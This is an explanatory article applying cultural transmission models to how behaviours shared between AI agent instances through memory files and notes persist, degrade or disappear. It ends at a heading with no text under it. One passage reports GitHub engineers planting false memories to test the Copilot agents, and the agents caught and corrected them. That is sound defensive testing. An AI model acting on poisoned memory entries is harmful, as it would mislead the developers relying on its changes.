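# Do Behaviours Shared Between AI Instances Persist When Memory Is Limited? What Cultural Transmission Models Predict

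## What does it mean for a shared behaviour to persist or be lost?

Cultural transmission is the passing of behaviour or information between individuals by observation, teaching or communication. Since the 1970s, biologists and anthropologists have built mathematical models of how learned behaviours in people and other animals spread through a group, change, and disappear as its members forget, leave or die. AI systems now also pass behaviour to one another, mostly by leaving notes, and between tasks they lose most of what they have learned. The models may therefore help to predict which behaviours shared between AI systems last.

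An AI coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software with little supervision, finds a shortcut while fixing a fault. The project's full set of tests takes an hour, but the tests for one module take two minutes and catch nearly every mistake, unless the change touches the configuration file. The agent records this in a note. The next day, a second copy of the same model reads the note and uses the shortcut. By then the first copy's session has ended and its working text is gone. What determines whether the shortcut is still in use a month later?

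Commercial tools already work much like this. GitHub (2026), the company behind the coding assistant Copilot, gives the example of a reviewing agent that notices that a version number must match in three files. The agent stores a short memory containing the rule, the three places in the code that support it, and the reason for it. An agent that later edits one of those files sees the memory and updates the other two. In GitHub's trial with working developers, 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes went into the code when the agent had memories, compared with 83% when it had none.

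A month is also a realistic deadline. When GitHub opened its memory feature to all paying users in January 2026, it announced that memories would expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). GitHub now says it deletes memories after 28 days without use. An agent that checks a memory and uses it may restart that period.

### A theory that counts carriers

The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman published the first quantitative theory of cultural change in 1973, in a paper that inspired a subdiscipline of anthropology, according to Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford’s Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*. Two books then set out the approach at length. In one, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman borrowed mutation, selection and random drift from evolutionary biology. They wrote equations for several routes of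 learning, such as parent to child, teacher to student and peer to peer, and applied the same framework to languages, epidemics and the spread of inventions.

*Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) also took its methods from population biology, and treated culture as a second system of inheritance that interacts with the genes. Its definition of culture, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, begins with "information capable of affecting individuals’ phenotypes". A phenotype is the set of an individual's observable traits, including its behaviour.

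The models start by counting. A variant is one of the alternative forms of a learned behaviour, such as one word for an object or one way of testing a program. A carrier is an individual that currently has the variant in memory. If *n* is the number of carriers, then from one time step to the next

*n*(next) = *n*(now) − carriers who forget or leave + individuals who acquire the variant.

The modeller writes each term as a function of the current numbers, for instance by assuming that every newcomer copies a random member of the group. Repeating the step many times shows whether the count grows, settles at some level or falls to zero.

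On this view, even a tradition that never seems to change needs an explanation. The people who carry on a two-century-old custom have been replaced several times, so new people must have learned it at least as fast as its carriers died. Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982) studied this stability in its own right in *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, and argued that each route of transmission affects it differently.

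### Four things that "persist" can mean

The count *n* captures only part of what people mean when they call a behaviour persistent. The word can refer to four states of affairs:

- An individual who learned the variant still remembers it.
- The group still has at least one carrier, whoever that is.
- The variant is still common in the group.
- The content of the variant is still the same.

A small model shows how far these can come apart. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, imagines five restaurants on an evening when nobody knows anything about the food. At each time step one new guest arrives and chooses a restaurant, and every guest already seated leaves with a probability of 2%. The newcomer goes by the crowd. With *n*ᵢ guests at restaurant *i*, the probability of choosing it is

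*p*ᵢ = (*n*ᵢ + 1) / [(*n*₁ + 1) + … + (*n*₅ + 1)].

Arrivals and departures balance when 2% of the guests equals one person, so the five restaurants together hold about 50 guests. Each guest stays for 50 steps on average. After 200 steps, each original guest has a 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, chance of still being at the table. On average, fewer than one of the original 50 remains, so almost nothing has persisted in the first sense of the word.

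A restaurant can still stay full through all of this, because newcomers copy guests who copied earlier guests. Whether it stays the fullest depends on how people copy. In Jansson's simulation with the formula above, the lead passes from one restaurant to another during the evening, so a former favourite may still have a few guests but no longer be a common choice. Jansson then adds conformity, a tendency to copy the majority more than in proportion to its size, by raising each (*n*ᵢ + 1) to a power greater than one. A single restaurant then comes to dominate, and the group's preference lasts far longer even though individual guests are no more loyal than before.

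The added 1 in the formula means that an empty restaurant can still attract the next guest, with a chance of 1 in 55 when the others hold 50 guests between them. A guest who chooses the empty restaurant copies nobody. When a behaviour reappears in this way, without being copied, the group has rediscovered it rather than kept it.

The model cannot represent the fourth sense, because it treats a restaurant only as a number from one to five. Suppose the most popular restaurant changes its chef and menu halfway through the evening but keeps its sign. People keep queueing, though the restaurant no longer serves the meal that started the queue. The same could happen to the testing shortcut. If successive agents shorten the note to "run only the tests for the module you changed", every agent on the project may still be following it a month later, but the note will have lost the exception for the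 configuration file, which made the shortcut safe.

Henrich and Boyd (2002) showed with a formal model that a population can replicate content accurately even when individuals copy it very inaccurately. To illustrate, if a learner has a 70% chance of getting a variant right from any one carrier, a learner who consults three carriers and goes with the majority is right about 78% of the time, provided that the mistakes are independent. A group that depends on a single record gets no such protection, because three readers of one garbled note do not make independent mistakes.

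### Where an AI system keeps what it has learned

For a person, remembering and being present in the group usually go together. An AI system keeps information in several places, and how long it lasts differs greatly between them. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes the model's parameters, the text in its context window, and external storage.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to text. An instance is one running copy of a model, and every instance of a given model has the same weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024) that each server loads the same file, from a copy that never changes. What an instance learns during a task therefore doesn't normally change the weights. Researchers are trying to train such information into the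 weights. In the experiments in *Route to Remember* (2026), this worked well for a user's recent information, but the model lost facts as they aged and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. Today's agents keep such information as text.

An instance's context is the text it can read while it works, which includes the instructions, the conversation, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. Context is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and current Claude models can take in up to one million of them, according to Anthropic. Two instances with the same weights behave differently because their contexts differ. The essay *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* stresses that instances have little in common beyond their weights, since they share no memory and many run only long enough to finish one small subtask. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang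 and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the experience specific to a session disappears when the session ends.

A context can also lose information before the session ends. When it is nearly full, the software replaces the conversation so far with a short summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, then reopens up to five files that the instance has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified, and reloads the project's main instruction file from disk. A remark that a user made only in conversation is lost unless the summary includes it. An instance that discovered the testing shortcut in the morning may therefore have lost it by the afternoon of the same session.

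The shortcut can outlast the session only if it is written down somewhere else. That could be a memory file, which an instance saves and the software loads in later sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that in Claude Code, the model decides what is worth noting. It keeps an index with one line per memory and puts the details in separate files. These files stay on one machine, so an instance working on the same project from a colleague's computer never sees them.

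A shared store, which several instances can read and write, has a wider reach. Copilot's memories of a project are available to the agents of every user who has access to the project and has the feature switched on. GitHub's agents are supposed to check each memory against the code before relying on it. To test this, the company's engineers planted false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. In every test case the agents detected the contradiction and stored a corrected version, so changes to stored content are sometimes improvements.

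When everything is written in one place, however, it can also be lost all at once. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, a guide to the same system in the company's code editor, an administrator who deletes a project memory removes it for everyone. In the classical models, no single teacher can make a whole village forget a custom.

Records also make the number of carriers an unreliable measure of loss. Overnight, when no session is running, the shortcut has no carriers, but it returns the next morning as soon as an instance reads the note. So for AI systems it makes sense to call a behaviour lost only when it has no carriers and no readable record.

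### Two limits: how much and how long

Memory can be limited in two ways. Capacity is how much it can hold at once, and duration is how long it holds a given item. A shelf with room for ten books has a capacity limit, and a library loan has a limit on duration. AI systems have both, in different combinations:

| Place | Who can read it | Capacity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | One instance | Up to 1 million tokens in current Claude models | Until compaction or the end of the session |
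| Memory file (Claude Code) | Later sessions on the same project and machine | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index load at the start; other files open on demand | Until the user or the model edits or deletes it |
| Shared store (Copilot) | Agents of all users with access to the project and memory switched on | The most recent memories load at the start | 28 days without use |
| Weights | Every instance of the model | Set by the size of the model | Until the developer replaces the model |

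A note in Claude Code's memory folder has no expiry date, but if its entry is on line 201 of the index, a new session starts without it. The record still exists, but no new session carries the variant. Copilot's store, by contrast, deletes a memory that no agent has needed for four weeks, even if it is correct and useful.

A capacity limit can act like a time limit when new material pushes out the old. The methods reviewed in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) include the sliding window, which keeps a fixed number of recent exchanges and drops everything earlier. An agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and keeps the last 200 forgets each one after four days. At ten exchanges a day, the same window covers 20 days.

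Cultural transmission models usually express duration as a forgetting rate, the chance that a carrier loses the variant in one time step. The average duration is the inverse of this rate, so Jansson's guests, who had a 2% chance of leaving at each step, stayed for 50 steps on average. The same average can result from different patterns of loss. If carriers forget at a constant rate and remember for 28 days on average, about 37% of them still remember on day 28, and a few remember for months. Under a fixed 28-day limit, they all forget when the limit is reached.

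Under Copilot's rule, by contrast, using a memory extends the time it is kept. Suppose the testing shortcut is relevant in one session out of fifty, at random, and each use restarts the note's 28-day period. On a project with five sessions a day, agents run 140 sessions in the first 28 days, and the chance that at least one of them uses the note is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰, or about 94%. With one session a day, the chance is 43%, so the note is more likely than not to expire at the end of those 28 days.

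## When is copying fast enough to make up for forgetting?

A short equation is enough to work out how fast people have to pick up a habit to replace the carriers who forget it.

Suppose a share *x* of the programmers in a large office of humans currently use the two-minute testing shortcut, and every programmer talks about testing with one random colleague a day. A programmer who doesn't know the shortcut has a chance *x* of talking to someone who does. Suppose also that half of these conversations pass the shortcut on. The fidelity of copying, which is the probability that a learner acquires a variant correctly from one carrier, is then 0.5. A share 1 − *x* of the office has yet to learn the shortcut, so the share of carriers grows by 0.5 × *x* × (1 − *x*) a day. The 0.5 in this formula is the copying rate *b*, which is the number of conversations a day multiplied by the fidelity.

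Meanwhile, carriers forget at a rate *m*, so the daily loss is *m* × *x*. The speed at which the share of carriers changes is the gain minus the loss:

d*x*/d*t* = *b* *x* (1 − *x*) − *m* *x*.

If people remember the shortcut for four days on average, *m* is 0.25 a day. When 10% of the office uses it, copying adds 4.5 percentage points a day and forgetting removes 2.5, so the shortcut spreads. When 80% use it, few colleagues are left to teach, so copying adds 8 points a day and forgetting removes 20. Copying and forgetting balance when half the office uses the shortcut.

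To find the balance in general, set the right-hand side to zero and divide by *x*. This gives *b*(1 − *x*) = *m*, or

*x* = 1 − *m*/*b*.

The result is above zero only if *b*/*m* is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of colleagues one carrier would teach before forgetting, in an office where nobody else knew the shortcut. If carriers remember the shortcut for four days, the ratio is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If they remember it for a day and a half, the ratio is only 0.75, so carriers do not replace themselves and the office loses the shortcut.

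Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that people can catch again after recovering, and call the ratio the basic reproduction number. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* applies the equation to behaviour and adds a term for people who take up the behaviour without any contact.

With *b* fixed at 0.5 a day, the long-run share of carriers depends on memory as follows:

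| Average memory | *b*/*m* | Long-run share of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 0.75 | 0% |
| 2 days | 1 | 0% |
| 2.5 days | 1.25 | 20% |
| 4 days | 2 | 50% |
| 10 days | 5 | 80% |
| 28 days | 14 | 93% |

Two extra days of memory matter much more near the threshold than far above it, where they have little effect. Extending memory from two days to four raises the shortcut's long-run share from zero to half the office, while extending it from ten days to 28 adds only 13 percentage points. Doubling the copying rate has the same effect on the long-run share as doubling the duration of memory.

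Below the threshold, copying is too slow to save a behaviour but can still delay its loss. If everyone in the office starts out using the shortcut and memory lasts a day and a half, about 10% still use it after one week and 2.6% after two. Without any copying, only 1% would still use it after one week. Seeing colleagues teach one another therefore doesn't prove that a habit will last.

At the balance point, the number of carriers equals the number of new carriers per day multiplied by the average number of days each remains one. Only this average affects the long-run share, so a fixed expiry date and a constant forgetting rate with the same average lead to the same share.

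### One teacher or several

A group can lose carriers of a behaviour even if nobody forgets it, because people die or leave and their successors start without it. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues studied this case in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010). In their models, each generation completely replaces the last, and its members learn from people picked at random from that earlier generation. These "cultural parents", called teachers here, may or may not be relatives.

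Suppose that each newcomer has one teacher and copies with a fidelity of *p*. To learn the variant, a newcomer needs a teacher who has it, which happens with probability *x*, and must then copy it successfully. The next generation's share is *p* × *x*. After *t* generations, the share that remains is

*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) × *p*ᵗ.

With a fidelity of 0.9, about 12% of the original share remains after 20 generations. Raising the fidelity to 0.99 leaves 82%, which slows the decline but does not stop it, because the share keeps shrinking at any fidelity below 1.

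Extra lessons from the same teacher do not solve the problem either. Three attempts with a fidelity of 0.5 each give a learner an 87.5% chance of learning the variant, but only if the teacher knows it. The share of individuals who know the variant therefore still shrinks by an eighth in every generation, and after 20 generations 7% of the original share is left.

Now let each newcomer make the same three attempts with three different teachers. The chance of failing with any one of them is 1 − 0.5*x*, and the newcomer misses the variant only by failing all three times. The next generation's share is

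*x*(next) = 1 − (1 − 0.5*x*)³.

If everyone starts with the variant, the share who have it falls to 87.5%, then 82%, then 80%, and settles near 76%. If only 1% start with it, the share grows by about half in each generation at first and climbs to the same 76%. The learners are no better at copying than before and get no more lessons. But a learner now needs only one of three attempts to succeed, whereas in the illustration based on Henrich and Boyd's work, three carriers helped a learner by outvoting each other's mistakes.

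With *n* teachers, the equation becomes *x*(next) = 1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ, and Enquist and colleagues prove that the variant persists if and only if

*n* × *p* > 1.

The proof starts with the case where the variant is rare. When *x* is very small, the right-hand side is close to *npx*, so the share grows if *np* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. As the variant becomes more common, growth slows because more of the successful lessons go to people who have already learned it. The share therefore settles at a single level between zero and one. Two teachers are enough to maintain the variant if the fidelity is above 0.5. With ten teachers, a fidelity of only 0.23 keeps it in 90% of the population.

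This is the same threshold as in the office. If every newcomer has *n* teachers and the population stays the same size, each adult teaches *n* newcomers on average, and *np* of them learn. In the office, a carrier with a four-day memory has four conversations before forgetting, and half of them succeed. A longer memory and more teachers per newcomer both give a carrier more chances to pass the variant on.

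In the model with generations, four teachers and a fidelity of 0.5 also give an average of two new carriers for each old one, but the long-run share of carriers is 91%, compared with 50% in the office. The shares differ because the office keeps losing carriers while it gains them, whereas nobody in the model with generations loses the variant before the next generation has learned it. Enquist and colleagues point out that forgetting would make it even harder for a variant to persist when each learner has only one teacher.

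### Can a single teacher ever be enough?

A variant that helps its carriers live longer gives them more time to teach, which could make up for poor copying. Enquist and colleagues calculated that, with a fidelity of 0.9 and one teacher per learner, carriers would have to survive more than 11% longer than others for the variant to persist, and 111% longer for 90% of the population to have it. Benefits that large are extremely unlikely. A fidelity of 0.9 is also extremely unlikely, judging by how closely learners resemble the people they learned from. Even birdsong, one of the most accurately copied behaviours in animals, has an error rate of 15 to 25% per generation, although young birds listen to several tutors.

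Anthropologists do report crafts that pass from a single parent to a child, such as arrowhead making from father to son and pottery from mother to daughter. These reports often identify the main teacher without ruling out others. One study found that Maya sons learned to hunt from their fathers in 64% of cases, from other relatives in 13% and from unrelated people in 23%. An apprentice who trains for years, like a sushi chef, may also reach a fidelity close to 1. Some crafts only need to last until something better replaces them.

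The equations so far assume that learners take whichever teachers they happen to meet. A learner who could always find a carrier without effort would learn the variant with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, however rare it was. More realistically, learners might look for successful people, who are more likely than average to know useful things. Enquist and colleagues compared taking a limited number of lessons from one successful person with taking some of them from people met at random. With ten lessons and a fidelity of 0.5, devoting all ten to one successful person is best only if carriers are more than 512 times as likely as other people to be successful. This is because a tenth lesson from the same person adds almost nothing, while a stranger may know something that person doesn't.

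Learning from a parent can still be valuable when individuals also learn from others. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning* models individuals who remember, forget and have many chances to learn from both. In this model, learning from a parent helps most when the environment changes at an intermediate rate and new solutions are hard to invent.

### Easy to learn, hard to keep

An individual gets its genes once, but it can drop a habit and take it up again. In *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) conclude from this difference that how easily people acquire a variant and how long they keep it are separate properties. People may acquire a variant easily but soon drop it, or the reverse.

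Imagine a training course that teaches a catchy rhyme and a dull checklist at every meeting. Of the people who don't currently use the rhyme, 60% pick it up at any given meeting, but 30% of those who do use it give it up. For the checklist, the figures are 30% and 5%. After one meeting, 60% of the class use the rhyme and 30% the checklist. By the fourth meeting the checklist is slightly ahead, with 70% against 67%. In the long run, the share of users is

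chance of acquiring / (chance of acquiring + chance of dropping),

which is 67% for the rhyme and 86% for the checklist. After a single meeting, nobody has had an opportunity to drop anything, so retention has no effect on the result. The more often people learn, the more it counts. In the end, halving the chance of dropping a variant does as much for it as doubling the chance of acquiring it.

Acerbi and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between people rather than variants. In their model, conservative individuals change less often than open ones, so conservatism tends to build up.

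Repeated learning also makes fads possible. Strimling and colleagues regard variants that spread quickly and disappear quickly as a specifically cultural pattern. The copying-and-forgetting equation produces this pattern if two variants compete for the same people, so that a carrier of one cannot take up the other until they forget the first. In one example, variant A has a copying rate of 2 a day and a one-day memory, while variant B has a copying rate of 0.6 a day and a ten-day memory. If each starts with 1% of the group, A spreads about twice as fast and peaks after a week at around 38%. But people who forget A can then take up B, which they remember for longer. B overtakes A around day 12, and by day 28 A has fallen below 0.1%. B eventually settles at 83%.

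Variant B wins because its *b*/*m* is 6, while A's is 2. Biologists use fitness similarly, as one number that predicts which variant will do best over time. According to Strimling and colleagues, culture has such a success index when individuals can learn many times, whether from parents, other adults or peers. When they have few opportunities to learn, it may be logically impossible to construct one. If so, "cultural fitness" has no meaning, and a single score for each variant cannot predict which will last.

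### Keeping what works

So far, we have assumed that carriers lose a behaviour at a fixed rate, whether or not it is useful to them. Real learners are more selective, and they also tend to keep doing what they already do. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* reports that in laboratory experiments where people can copy someone else, try something new or repeat what they did before, they mostly repeat. The paper's view, as its title indicates, is that this repetition can help better variants spread.

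McElreath, Boesch and colleagues (2017), in *Complex Dynamics from Simple Cognition*, modelled learners who test what they copy. A young chimpanzee, for instance, might watch an adult fish for termites with a stick. It tries the technique, keeps it if termites come out, and otherwise tries to invent something of its own. Three probabilities describe the process:

- *s* is the chance that an attempt to invent a working technique succeeds.
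- *d* is the chance that a learner rejects a technique that doesn't work.
- *e* is the chance that a learner wrongly rejects one that does, perhaps because it copied the movement badly.

Let *q* be the share of the population with a working technique, and let each learner copy one random adult. Out of the learners who copy a working technique, a share *e*(1 − *s*) reject it and then fail to invent another. Out of those who copy a useless one, a share *ds* reject it and invent something that works. The population is in balance when *q* × *e*(1 − *s*) = (1 − *q*) × *ds*, which gives

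*q* = *ds* / [*ds* + *e*(1 − *s*)].

Suppose that only one individual in a hundred can invent the technique, that learners always recognise failure, and that they wrongly reject a working technique 10% of the time. Then 9% of the population end up with it, about nine times as many as could have invented it. If wrong rejections fall to 1%, half the population have it. This gain depends on learners' ability to test techniques. If they reject working and failing techniques equally often, *d* equals *e*, the formula reduces to *q* = *s*, and no amount of copying makes the technique more common.

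A second teacher also helps. If a learner watches two adults and can learn a working technique from either, over 80% of the population acquire it even when it is very hard to invent. This fits the earlier threshold, since two teachers multiplied by a fidelity of 0.9 gives 1.8.

The results are more surprising when individuals live through many rounds of learning. In this version of the model, McElreath and colleagues gave each individual a 1% chance of dying per round. Individuals try every round to learn a working technique, then keep it until the environment changes and it stops working. Even when half of all attempts to copy a working technique failed and the environment changed every ten rounds on average, more than 80% of the population had one. The forgetting rate in the first equation is now tiny. A carrier who forgets nothing and lives for a hundred rounds can pass a technique on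 dozens of times, even with a fidelity of 0.5. A low success rate in a single short experiment is therefore weak evidence that a species cannot sustain traditions.

McElreath and colleagues warn against taking the exact percentages literally, because they are averages that hide the period after each change, when few individuals have a solution. The mechanism also depends on learners noticing when something fails. A learner who tries termite fishing can tell within minutes whether it works. But the testing shortcut works on nearly every change even without its exception for the configuration file, so most programmers who try that version will decide to keep it.

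### What the equations leave out

*Extra Material*, a course text from the University of Oslo's CCSE, lists simplifications that it credits to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman. People adopt an innovation in a single step, all of them adopt it equally readily, and any two people are equally likely to come into contact. The office equation makes all these assumptions.

Adoption in one step is the most consequential of them. In the model in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, learners must encounter a behaviour repeatedly before they pick it up, so the chance of learning it depends on the square of its frequency among their contacts. Replacing *x* with *x*² in the copying term of the office equation gives

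d*x*/d*t* = *b* *x*² (1 − *x*) − *m* *x*.

The balance point now requires *x*(1 − *x*) = *m*/*b*. Since *x*(1 − *x*) is never larger than a quarter, *b*/*m* has to be at least 4, rather than just above 1. Even then, a rare behaviour dies out. With *b*/*m* = 5, the behaviour settles at 72% of the group if more than about 28% have it at the start, and disappears if fewer do. A group could maintain an old custom indefinitely but be unable to revive it after most members had dropped it.

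Equal contact with everyone is also unrealistic. Programmers who use the shortcut may sit together and tell one another what they already know. McElreath and colleagues simulated groups of roughly 10 to 50 individuals, some of whom moved between groups. When a working technique was very hard to invent, movement mattered a great deal because it let one group's invention reach the others before the environment changed. If 10% of individuals moved each round, small groups did almost as well as large ones.

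Counting a single variant also doesn't show whether a group will come to share one way of doing things. Enquist and colleagues imagined several equally good ways of opening a nut, where individuals who fail to learn one from others invent one themselves. If each individual has a single teacher, every method stays equally common. With six methods, the chance that two random individuals use the same one is below one in six. In simulations where individuals had several teachers, one method could become the custom through early chance, even though it was no better than the rest.

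Behaviours can also change how other behaviours spread. In *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution*, Jansson, Enquist and colleagues (2024) modelled traits such as persuasiveness and teaching ability, which people can learn from others. A persuasive person passes on their persuasiveness along with their other behaviours. The copying rate *b* of the testing shortcut may therefore depend more on who uses it than on the shortcut itself.

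Finally, the equations treat *x* as a smooth share of a very large population. In an office of eight people, the last two who know the shortcut may happen to forget it in the same week, even if *b*/*m* is well above 1.

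## How can a group lose a behaviour that most of its members had?

Chance alone can remove a popular behaviour from a small group. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines ten adults, eight of whom make barbed spears while two prefer simple ones. Suppose that ten young people replace them, and that each copies one adult picked at random. On average, eight of the newcomers will make barbed spears, but about one time in three, seven or fewer will. When that happens, the next generation has fewer barbed-spear makers to copy, and a few more unlucky draws can eliminate the barbed spear. Anthropologists call this drift, meaning that variants become more or less common because of chance in who copies whom.

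Random copying favours neither kind of spear, so the expected share of barbed spears is 80% after one round of copying and still 80% after a hundred. But no actual group stays at 80% forever. Once everyone makes the same kind of spear, nobody can learn the other kind, and the share stops changing. Every group therefore ends up at either 0% or 100%. The average over many groups can only remain 80% if barbed spears win in 80% of them and disappear from the other 20%. In general, a group eventually loses a variant that a share *p* of its members have with probability

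1 − *p*.

One variant takes over sooner in small groups, as Derex and Mesoudi explain in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*. If the barbed spear starts with an 80% share, one kind of spear takes over after roughly as many rounds as the group has members, or about ten rounds in a group of ten and a thousand in a group of a thousand. The barbed spear has a 20% chance of losing, whatever the size of the group.

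If people also invent new kinds of spear, no victory is final. Suppose that each newcomer has a small probability *u* of inventing a variant instead of copying one. In a group of *N*, a new variant starts with a share of 1/*N*, so by the rule above it has a 1/*N* chance of taking over. The group produces *N* × *u* inventions per round, so successful takeovers occur at a rate of

*Nu* × 1/*N* = *u*.

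How often a group's custom changes does not depend on the group's size. If one newcomer in a thousand invents a new variant, the custom changes about once in a thousand rounds, whether the group has ten members or a hundred. Larger groups have more variants in use at once, however. When 1% of newcomers invent a variant, two random members use the same one about 83% of the time in a group of ten, but only 5% of the time in a group of a thousand. A steady supply of new variants keeps a group from becoming uniform, but it also guarantees that every existing variant will eventually disappear, unless someone invents it again.

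### How long can copying hold off a chance loss?

In the spear example, everybody copies somebody. In the office from the previous section, programmers could also forget the testing shortcut. In a real office, chance eventually brings the number of carriers to zero, even if *b*/*m*, the number of colleagues a carrier would teach before forgetting, is above 1 and the equation predicts that the shortcut will last forever.

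Luczak, in *Extinction time for the weaker of two competing stochastic SIS logistic epidemics*, gives a formula for the average wait until this happens, crediting Barbour (1976) and Andersson and Djehiche (1998). Let *R* stand for *b*/*m*, and let one unit of time be the average duration of memory. For a large group of *N* in which *R* is above 1, the average wait is approximately

√(2π/*N*) × *R*/(*R* − 1)² × exp(*gN*), where *g* = ln *R* − 1 + 1/*R*.

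The notation exp(*gN*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *gN*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The wait therefore grows exponentially with the size of the group. If *R* is 2, *g* is about 0.193, and each additional member lengthens the wait by roughly a fifth:

| Group size | Average wait, in memory lengths | Average wait with a four-day memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 month |
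| 20 | 53 | 7 months |
| 50 | 11,000 | 120 years |
| 100 | 120 million | 1.3 million years |

The deterministic equation predicts that half the programmers in all four offices will use the shortcut indefinitely. That is true in practice for an office of 100, but an office of eight is expected to lose the shortcut within weeks. The figures for small groups are rough because the formula becomes exact only as *N* grows. For a group of 20 that starts with ten carriers, a step-by-step calculation gives 68 memory lengths, rather than the formula's 53.

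The time until a group loses the behaviour also varies widely around its average. In large groups, according to Luczak, it follows an exponential distribution, so the risk of loss is the same every day, however long the behaviour has already lasted. A group whose average wait is 53 memory lengths has about a one-in-six chance of losing the behaviour within the first ten.

In a large group, a modest change in memory can greatly change how long a behaviour lasts. In an office of 100, shortening the average memory from four days to three lowers *R* from 2 to 1.5, and the expected wait before the behaviour disappears falls from over a million years to about two decades. All of these estimates assume that people forget independently of one another. If a single event, such as the deletion of a record they all rely on, can make everyone forget at once, a large group is no safer than a small one.

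### Why accurate copying lets a culture grow

More accurate copying also raises *R*. Enquist and colleagues had already found that a behaviour's lifetime increases exponentially with copying fidelity. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) examined how fidelity affects a group's whole stock of skills. People can refine a technique, or combine it with another, only while the group still has it.

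Lewis and Laland's simulation tracks a group's skills without following individual members. The group starts with two of the ten simple skills it could invent. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another simple skill, combines two existing skills, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland reasoned that worse copying leads to more frequent loss, so they represented fidelity by the share of steps that were losses, which they varied between 20% and 70%.

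In the simulation, small reductions in the loss rate were enough to turn a limited set of skills into one that kept accumulating. The rates of combination and modification mattered less, and the rate of inventing simple skills from scratch hardly mattered. The change is sharp partly because exactly one event happens per step, so a group that loses a skill in more than half of the steps cannot keep adding to its stock. Even so, the result suggests that a group that keeps losing its techniques gains little from more inventors, because their inventions disappear before anyone can build on them.

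### Henrich's model of lost skills

Drift removes useful and useless variants alike. Henrich wanted to explain why the most difficult skills seemed to disappear in Tasmania while simpler ones survived or even improved. People could walk there from Australia until rising seas flooded the land between them, 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

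Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. About 500 years later, bone tools disappeared from the Tasmanian record. Stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer.

In Henrich's model, each of *N* people has some level of skill at a task such as making nets. All learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them do worse than this expert, because they miss details or misunderstand what they see. A few do better, through luck or experiment. Henrich represents their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The most common result, at the peak of the curve, is a distance *a* below the expert's level. The spread of the results is *c*.

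The average skill of the group then changes for three reasons:

- Learners aim at the expert, who in a group of *N* is on average *c* × ln *N* better than the mean.
- The typical learner falls short of the expert by *a*.
- The few very good results in the long tail raise the learners' average by 0.577*c*.

Adding these up gives the change in average skill per round of learning:

change = −*a* + *c*(0.577 + ln *N*).

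If the result is negative, the group gets worse at the skill with every round, even though everyone learns from the best person available. Setting it to zero gives the critical size of the group:

*N* = exp(*a*/*c* − 0.577).

A group needs about 83 learners to maintain a skill with *a*/*c* = 5 and about 615 for a harder skill with *a*/*c* = 7. Each increase of 1 in *a*/*c* multiplies the required number by 2.7.

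In one example, Henrich considers a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000. By his formula, the larger group can maintain skills with a ratio *a*/*c* of up to 8.9, and the smaller group can maintain those up to 7.5. Only skills with ratios between 7.5 and 8.9 switch from improvement to decline. People keep getting better at simpler skills, though more slowly, which would explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimated that Tasmania itself had about 800 learners. He started from a population of 4,000, excluded children and older people, and halved the remainder because men and women did different work. He had no measurements of *a* or *c* for real tools and hoped that archaeologists would obtain them by experiment.

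Henrich's model could also explain why the Tasmanians never regained bone tools, which drift does not. If they had lost the tools by bad luck, someone should have reinvented them in the following 3,500 years, and such a useful technique should have spread again. Under Henrich's assumptions, people may well have reinvented lost techniques many times, but a group below the critical size would keep them only briefly, because each new set of learners would do slightly worse than the people they learned from.

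In Henrich's equations, the critical size stays the same if people copy the best person only part of the time and their parents otherwise, though the average skill rises or falls more slowly. This result depends on the unstated assumption that children lose no skill, on average, when they learn from their parents, because the equations predict no change at all in a group that copies only parents. Enquist and colleagues' estimates of fidelity, in the previous section, make that assumption hard to believe.

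Variation among learners helps the group in this model because it produces the exceptional results that others can copy. *N* therefore has to count learners whose results differ, and a thousand AI instances that tend to make the same mistakes may amount to far fewer than a thousand learners. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who use AI in creative work. In one comparison, it assumes, without measurements, that letting AI produce most of the work halves both *a* and *c*, while using AI only for suggestions reduces *a* by 20% and *c* by 5%. The group that lets AI produce most of the work starts out ahead, but the other group overtakes it after 18 generations. This happens because, in Henrich's formula, halving both *a* and *c* leaves the critical group size unchanged but halves the speed of any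 improvement.

### Does group size really matter?

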